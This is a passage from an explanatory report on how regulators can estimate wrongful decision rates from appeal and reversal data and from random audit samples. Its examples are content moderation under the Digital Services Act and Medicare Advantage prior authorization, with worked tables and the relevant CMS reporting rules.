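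Nobody can test the reported 97% against the number of reversals, because the platform calculated the percentage from that number. The two would match even if half the removals were wrong. Reversals can, however, be used to check an accuracy figure from a random sample. If a sample indicated 98% accuracy across a million removals, it would imply about 20,000 wrongful removals, and 30,000 genuine reversals would then reveal a problem with the sample or with one of the counts.

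Schwemer (2024), in *Decision Quality and Errors in Content Moderation*, recognised that complaints understate error because people don't contest every wrongful decision, and proposed using an estimate of the share that goes uncontested. In the example, he would have to estimate the 70,000 wrongful removals that the platform never reversed, and the result would depend on his assumptions about who complains. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this estimate by treating the number of reversals only as a minimum for the number of errors.

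That minimum can show that a platform missed an accuracy target only if the platform set one in advance. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose how accurate their systems were, but it doesn't require them to set a target.

Agarwal and colleagues propose adding a published target for each defined group of decisions. They acknowledge that a platform could protect itself by choosing an easy target, and suggest requiring it to publish the one its own managers use. The platform could also change which posts the target covers, so they would require it to fix that definition and publish it with the target. These safeguards would help, but a regulator would need access to internal documents to know whether managers were using the published target. Agarwal and colleagues work for Meta, which owns Instagram and would have to meet the requirement they propose.

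### Fifty million reversals

The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems over two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In its headline, the Commission credited the Act with allowing these reversals. It could equally have described them as nearly 50 million decisions that platforms had to take back, and the total alone is not enough to determine which description is more apt.

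The total also doesn't show how good any particular platform's decisions are, because it combines companies, languages and kinds of content. It doesn't include the number of decisions users could have contested, which is needed to calculate even a lower limit on the error rate. A company that makes poor decisions but gets few complaints could contribute almost nothing to the 50 million.

The 52% overturn rate at out-of-court settlement bodies comes from far fewer cases. Users contested an average of about 41 million decisions with the platforms every six months, roughly 23,000 for each dispute those bodies reviewed in the first half of 2025. The gap between 30% and 52% may reflect stricter outside reviewers, stronger cases or both. If platforms wrongly rejected some complaints, the 50 million reversals undercount the errors that users reported.

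### Publication rules for US insurers

In the United States, CMS's 2024 rule CMS-0057-F requires insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal Marketplace to publish prior authorization figures every year. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, they must list the services that need approval and give the percentages of requests they approved and denied, along with average and median response times. They must also publish the share of appealed standard requests that they approved after appeal, but not the number of appeals or the outcomes of urgent ones.

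Readers need the numbers of denials and appeals to judge what a published overturn rate implies about wrongful denials. The sample figures in CMS's optional template describe an imaginary insurer that denies 10,000 requests, receives 5,000 appeals and approves 3,000 of them, an overturn rate of 60%. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 30% and 80% of the insurer's denials were wrongful. An insurer with 10,000 denials, 50 appeals and 30 approvals would also report 60%, but under the same assumption its wrongful denial rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%.

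The regulators who wrote the rule expected people to use these figures when choosing insurance, according to KFF. A shopper who sees that an insurer approved 60% of appealed requests cannot tell whether the insurer makes many mistakes or is unusually willing to correct them. For the same reason, it is hard to predict whether publication will encourage insurers to raise or lower the figure.

A newer proposal, CMS-0062-P, would fill several of the gaps. This table compares the two rules, using a summary by CMS.

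| Information | CMS-0057-F | CMS-0062-P |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved and denied | Percentages | Counts and percentages |
| Standard requests approved after appeal | Percentage | Count and percentage |
| Standard requests still denied after appeal | Optional | Count and percentage |
| Outcomes of appeals of urgent requests | Optional | Counts and percentages |
| Prescription drugs | Not included | Separate figures, including appeal outcomes |

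As of April 2026 this was still a proposal, and insurers would have to comply only after CMS issued a final rule. The first drug figures would appear in 2028 and cover 2027. For Medicare Advantage, they would include only drugs payable under Part B, mostly those a doctor or nurse administers, so figures for most pharmacy prescriptions would remain unpublished.

The added counts would let anyone calculate limits on the wrongful denial rate for each Medicare Advantage contract. They would also reveal some of the ways an operator can lower its overturn rate. In the earlier example, rejecting sound appeals leaves appeals at 140 while reversals fall, and approving clear cases at the start reduces denials to 900. But the operator that deterred 60 people from appealing with vague letters and the one that fixed 60 denials by phone would both publish 1,000 denials, 80 appeals and 40 reversals. To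 distinguish them, a regulator would need a log of denials that staff reversed informally, or would have to ask patients who never appealed what happened to their requests.

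## How can appeals and random samples be combined in an audit?

Appeal records cover every denial, but they contain no direct evidence about whether the unappealed ones were correct. A random sample of files includes unappealed denials too, but experts can read only a few hundred files. An audit can combine the two sources in what statisticians call a two-phase sample. The regulator starts with inexpensive information about every denial, such as whether anyone appealed it and how the appeal ended, and then pays experts to re-review some of the files.

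### The two-phase estimate

Every denial belongs to one of three groups: the plan reversed it on appeal, upheld it on appeal, or never received an appeal. Adding up the wrongful denials in each group and dividing by D gives

W/D = (R/D) × (1 − ε) + ((A − R)/D) × u + ((D − A)/D) × x

As before, ε is the false-reversal share, u is the share of upheld denials that were wrong, and x is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Appeal records give the size of each group. The experts estimate ε, u and x by re-reviewing a random sample from each group.

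As in the check for false reversals, they should not see appeal results or documents that arrived after the first decision.

The group sizes below come from KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024. The error shares are invented.

| Group | Share of all denials | Wrongful in the sample | Contribution to W/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed on appeal | 9.28% | 90% | 8.35 points |
| Upheld on appeal | 2.22% | 10% | 0.22 points |
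| Never appealed | 88.50% | 10% (40 of 400) | 8.85 points |
| All denials | 100% | | 17.42% |

The estimated wrongful denial rate is 17.4%. Without the 400 unappealed files, the audit could only have placed the rate between 8.6% and 97.1%. About half of the wrongful denials in this example were never appealed. The audit also makes it unnecessary to assume a value for k, because people appealed about 49% of the wrongful denials and 3.5% of the rightful ones, which gives a k of about 14.

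Sampling error in the unappealed group gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(x × (1 − x)/n) × (D − A)/D = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) × 0.885 ≈ 2.6 points

where n is the number of unappealed files in the sample. The other two samples add little, because their groups are small. If the experts read 100 files from each, the total margin is 2.7 points.

Auditors already scale up samples in this way. HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply with Federal and State Requirements* estimates that 5,677 of a Medicaid plan's denials in 2023, or 21%, broke at least one requirement. But some of those violations were late notices or notices in the wrong language, so 21% isn't a wrongful denial rate as defined here. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* reports that CMS reviews a sample of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials every year, and recommends that CMS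 require states to do the same for their Medicaid plans.

### How many files to review

Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

| Unappealed files reviewed | Margin if 10% are wrongful | Margin if 50% are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 points | 8.7 points |
| 400 | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,600 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |

A regulator with no estimate of the error rate can use the last column to plan the sample, since the margin is widest when half the denials are wrongful. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018) recommends this kind of worst-case calculation when auditors have no earlier estimate. The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If a sample of 400 files contained no errors, the formula would give a margin of zero, although the true rate in that group could still be about 0.7%.

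The number of unappealed denials has little effect on the margin of error unless the sample includes a large share of them. A sample of 400 is about as informative for 3.6 million unappealed denials as for 36,000. The margin is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of unappealed denials and n is the sample size. For a small plan with 1,000 unappealed denials, a sample of 400 would give a margin of 2.0 points instead of 2.6. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses this correction in a human check of software that had classified 19,405 publications.

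This makes a national estimate more practical than separate estimates for each insurer. Reading 400 files for each of the 320 contracts that had at least 50 appeals in 2016 would take 128,000 reviews.

Sorting denials by appeal result gives a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews, because files within a group tend to be alike. If the regulator in the example spread 600 reviews across the three groups in proportion to their size, the margin would be 2.4 points. A plain random sample that ignored appeals would need about 960 reviews to match it. But the 600 would include only about 13 upheld denials, too few to measure u, so a regulator interested in the plan's appeal reviewers would have to review more upheld denials.

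Missing files can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose the plan can't produce 20 of the 400 unappealed files, and the experts find 40 errors in the other 380. Between 10% and 15% of the sampled decisions were then wrong. The regulator should report that range or count the missing files against the plan, because excluding them would reward the plan for losing its worst files.

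The experts also make mistakes. If they recognise a share r of wrongful denials and wrongly object to a share f of sound ones, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With r at 95% and f at 3%, the correction lowers the measured 17.4% to 15.7%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this correction at the social media company Pinterest when their reviewer, a language model, makes large enough errors to matter. They estimate r and f by having people check a random part of the same sample. Wrongful objections matter most when real errors are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged posts break no rule.

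### Sampling the riskiest files more often

A regulator can review fewer files by concentrating on those more likely to contain errors, as long as it knows each file's chance of selection. In this invented example, a risk score divides 10,000 unappealed denials into two groups.

| Risk score | Denials | Files reviewed | Errors found | Denials each file stands for | Estimated wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
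| High | 1,000 | 60 | 33 | 16.7 | 550 |
| Low | 9,000 | 220 | 11 | 40.9 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 44 | | 1,000 |

The 280 reviews give about the same margin of error as 400 reviews of files chosen with equal chances. Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 16% (44 errors in 280 files), well above the correct 10%. The weights are exact because the regulator set the chances of selection itself.

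According to *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), such a correction works only if every case has a known chance of selection above zero. If the regulator never opened a low-risk file, it would know nothing about 9,000 of the denials. Opening too few would also make the estimate less precise. With 250 high-risk files and only 30 low-risk ones, each low-risk file would represent 300 denials, and the margin of error for the wrongful denial rate would grow to about six percentage points.

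The score doesn't have to be accurate, because the weights remove the bias even when the score is bad, though a bad score wastes reviews and widens the margin of error. Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to rule-breaking posts. Its safety software affects which posts are sampled but isn't used to determine whether they broke a rule. Dobi and colleagues also found that these estimates correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. This is some evidence, from a different setting, that complaints are a poor substitute for a sample.

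A language model could read many more files than doctors can. Suppose one reads every unappealed denial and flags 14% as wrongful. Doctors re-review a random 400 and find that the model wrongly flagged 5% of the files and missed errors in another 1%. The corrected estimate is 14% − 5% + 1% = 10%. Its margin of error is 2.1 points instead of 2.6, because the doctors' sample is used only to estimate the model's mistakes. Ao and colleagues develop a method like this that directs human checks to the cases where the model is least reliable. In their simulations, this cut the total cost by about half compared with checking all cases at the same rate.

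### Why approvals need a sample too

An audit that covers only denials can make an improvement look like a decline. In the next example, two versions of a plan's software handle the same 13,000 requests, of which 11,574 meet Medicare's rules.

| Version | Denials | Wrongful denials | Wrongful denial rate | Wrongful approvals | Share of valid requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% | 600 | 1.5% |
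| New | 500 | 100 | 20.0% | 1,026 | 0.9% |

The new version has a higher wrongful denial rate, but it refuses fewer patients who qualify. It also approves 426 more requests that break the rules. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the extra care costs and whether it harms anyone. Auditors need to review approvals to identify this trade-off.

The last column may be the most useful to patients because it shows the chance that a plan will refuse a request it should approve. Calculating it requires the number of valid requests, most of which were approved.

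There are so many approvals that small errors in the audit matter. A sample of 400 of the old version's 12,000 approvals would give an estimate of 600 wrongful approvals, give or take about 260. If the reviewers wrongly objected to even 2% of sound approvals, they would add more than 200 to that estimate. A regulator would do well to review more of the approvals that were for expensive services or that the software made without human review.

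### Comparing one year with another

The reversed share of denials can rise because people appeal more, even if decisions stay the same. For any two years,

change in R/D = average overturn rate × change in appeal rate + average appeal rate × change in overturn rate

The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If the 2019 overturn rate was 82% (KFF puts it above 80%), the reversed share rose by 3.13 percentage points. The increase in appeals added 3.25 points, and the slightly lower overturn rate subtracted 0.12.

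The rise in appeals could still reflect either more errors or more willingness to contest them, and a sample of unappealed denials from each year could distinguish between the two. If the wrongful denial rate was 17.4% in both years, and ε and u also stayed the same, then more errors went unappealed in 2019. In that case, 12.7% of unappealed denials would have been wrongful in 2019, compared with 10% in 2024. If the share was instead 10% in both years, the wrongful denial rate rose from 14.9% to 17.4%.

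Comparing two years requires larger samples than estimating a single year's rate because both estimates have sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12.7% and 10%, the auditors would need about 2,200 unappealed files from each year.

### A sudden change after a software update

Suppose a plan installs new software on July 1, and the share of its denials that are reversed rises from 9% to 14% within a month. The timing suggests that the software caused the increase, but only if the plan counted properly and little else changed.

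An audit must count each reversal in the month of the denial, regardless of when the appeal ended. Suppose appeals take two months and the update doubles monthly denials from 1,000 to 2,000. The 90 reversals recorded in July come from May's 1,000 denials, so dividing them by July's 2,000 denials gives 4.5%. The plan's error rate would seem to have halved, even though the plan eventually reverses 9% of every month's denials. Patients in both periods must also have had the same amount of time to appeal.

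The requests should be similar before and after the update. If the plan exempted its most reliable doctors from prior authorization in the same month, the remaining requests would be weaker and the denials would differ too. New denial letters, staff targets or coverage rules, or a decision to concede more appeals, could also change the result. Auditors can check for such effects by looking at services that the update didn't affect. If the reversed share for those services rose from 9% to 10%, the software could explain about four of the five points but probably not all five.

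The change also has to be larger than chance would produce. With 200 denials a month, the margin of error is about six points, so a rise from 9% to 14% could be due to chance. With 2,000 denials a month, the margin is about two points, and the same rise is well outside it.

Even if a change in the overturn rate passes all these checks, it reflects only reversals, so experts should re-review samples of unappealed denials from before and after July 1. A plan could avoid most of the difficulty by randomly assigning requests to the old and new versions for a few weeks.

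Operators might also compare current reversals with the upper limit from an old audit. Unlike the comparison with a current audit, this can detect worsening decisions, because the old limit is fixed. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the false-alarm rate of this method depends on sampling error in the old audit and on whether the mix of decisions or people's willingness to appeal has changed. They leave the design of a reliable version to later work.

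### Contractors and groups of patients

Contractors may also receive different mixes of requests, which makes their overall denial rates hard to compare. For example, according to HHS OIG, plans denied nursing home residents' requests for nursing facility care far more often than other people's. To compare contractors fairly, an analyst would calculate each one's denial rates separately for residents and everyone else, then weight those rates using the same mix of the two groups for every contractor. The analyst should also adjust for the type of service.

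Groups of patients can have identical appeal records but very different error rates. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 denials, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrongful denials appealed | 60% | 30% |
| Appeals | 75 | 75 |
| Reversals | 60 | 60 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongful denials never appealed | 40 | 140 |
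| Wrongful share of unappealed denials | 4% | 15% |

Group B has twice as many wrongful denials but is half as likely to appeal them, perhaps because its members get less help from their doctors. Every figure a plan could calculate from its appeals is the same for both groups. A sample of 400 unappealed files from each group would clearly show the difference, with about 17 errors in group A and 61 in group B.

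A national sample might include too few files from a small group to produce a reliable estimate for that group. If a group received 5% of all denials, a random sample of 400 denials would include about 20 of its files. The regulator would need to sample that group more heavily, then weight the results to get the overall estimate. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people who appeal less get less protection from checks based on reversals, and they say nobody should present such checks as evidence of fairness.

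### A record for each case

Most of these comparisons require data on individual requests. CMS has not yet carried out HHS OIG's recommendation to collect such data regularly, but its pilot would partly meet it. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025), a CMS memo to insurers, lists the draft fields. Plans would report every quarter, with the first pilot data due in late 2026. The last column below covers decisions about care, not payment claims.

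| Record to keep | Purpose | In CMS's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Service, diagnosis and dates | Comparing similar requests | Yes |
| A number linking each appeal to its denial | Matching reversals to the right denials | Yes |
| Contractor's name | Comparing contractors | Only whether one took part |
| Software, version and output | Comparing versions | No |
| What the human reviewer saw and changed | Separating human from software errors | Only the reviewer's type of qualification |
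| Evidence on file at the first decision | Re-reviewing the denial fairly | No |
| New evidence on appeal | Estimating ε | No |
| Reason for reversal | Finding faults to fix | No |

With the linking number, CMS can count reversals by the date of the original denial and draw audit samples from a complete list of denials already sorted by appeal result. CMS would still have to request the medical files for the cases it selects.

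The draft has codes for why a plan denied a request or upheld part of a denial, but none for why it overturned a denial. A plan that overlooked a page in its own file and a plan that received a new scan would both enter "fully favorable".

During public comment, some people asked for a field recording whether the plan had used AI in a decision. In its published response, CMS instead agreed to add another suggested field, for whether the approved service differed from the one requested. It said it would consider the other suggestions for future updates. A yes-or-no field for AI would be of limited use because plans use software in many ways.

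### What to publish

Case records contain private medical details, so the public would normally see only totals. Agarwal and colleagues propose an eight-item profile of what an operator must publish before outsiders can check its claims. They wrote it for online platforms, but it adapts well to a health plan. The plan in the right-hand column is imaginary.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact group of decisions | Scans denied in March by version 4.2 of the software |
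| Number of decisions, and number open to appeal | 10,000 denials, all open to appeal |
| Reversals of those decisions, and confirmed misses | 900 reversals; wrongful approvals not known |
| A target set in advance | No more than 5% of these denials wrongful |
| The source of each accuracy figure | A random sample of 400 files |
| The assumed ε, and the value at which the finding would fail | 10% assumed; fails at 44% |
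| The threshold for "uninformative", and this group's result | At least 8% of denials appealed; actual figure 11% |
| The conclusion | Target missed: at least 8.1% wrongful |

If the plan has also done a two-phase audit, it should publish the size of each group, the number of files reviewed, the errors found and the chances of selection, so that anyone can recalculate the estimate.

Of these items, operators are least likely to offer the target, because they can be blamed for missing it. Agarwal and colleagues would require targets only for groups large enough for the check to be informative, and would have operators publish the share of their groups that have a target.

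US rules are moving slowly in this direction. According to KFF, CMS told insurers in July 2026 that it expects them to include counts with their published percentages, but it still doesn't require this. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. *The Push for Medicare Advantage Transparency* (Patil and Socker, 2026) reports that two House committees advanced a set of transparency bills that July, some of them on prior authorization, and nearly all without an opposing vote.

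Massachusetts has shown that more detailed figures can lead to action. In 2025 it required insurers to submit counts for each category of service. It then banned prior authorization for many kinds of in-network care, including some that insurers had nearly always approved.

### Reading an appeal record

Until better data exist, auditors can at least use the appeal and overturn rates to decide which files to open first. "High" and "low" in the table are relative terms, best judged against other plans' figures for the same service.

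| Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Example (appeal rate, overturn rate) | Possible explanations | Files to sample first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 (18%, 95%) | Many wrongful denials; missing paperwork; a plan that concedes most appeals | Reversed denials, then unappealed ones |
| High | Low | Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 (36%, 36%) | High stakes that make weak cases worth appealing; reviewers who repeat the first mistake | Upheld denials |
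| Low | High | Medicare Advantage care and payment, 2014–16 (1.1%, 75%) | People appealing only the clearest errors; many good cases that nobody appeals | Unappealed denials |
| Low | Low | HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 (0.3%, 34%) | Few errors; errors corrected without an appeal; a difficult process with unsympathetic reviewers | Unappealed denials, then upheld ones |
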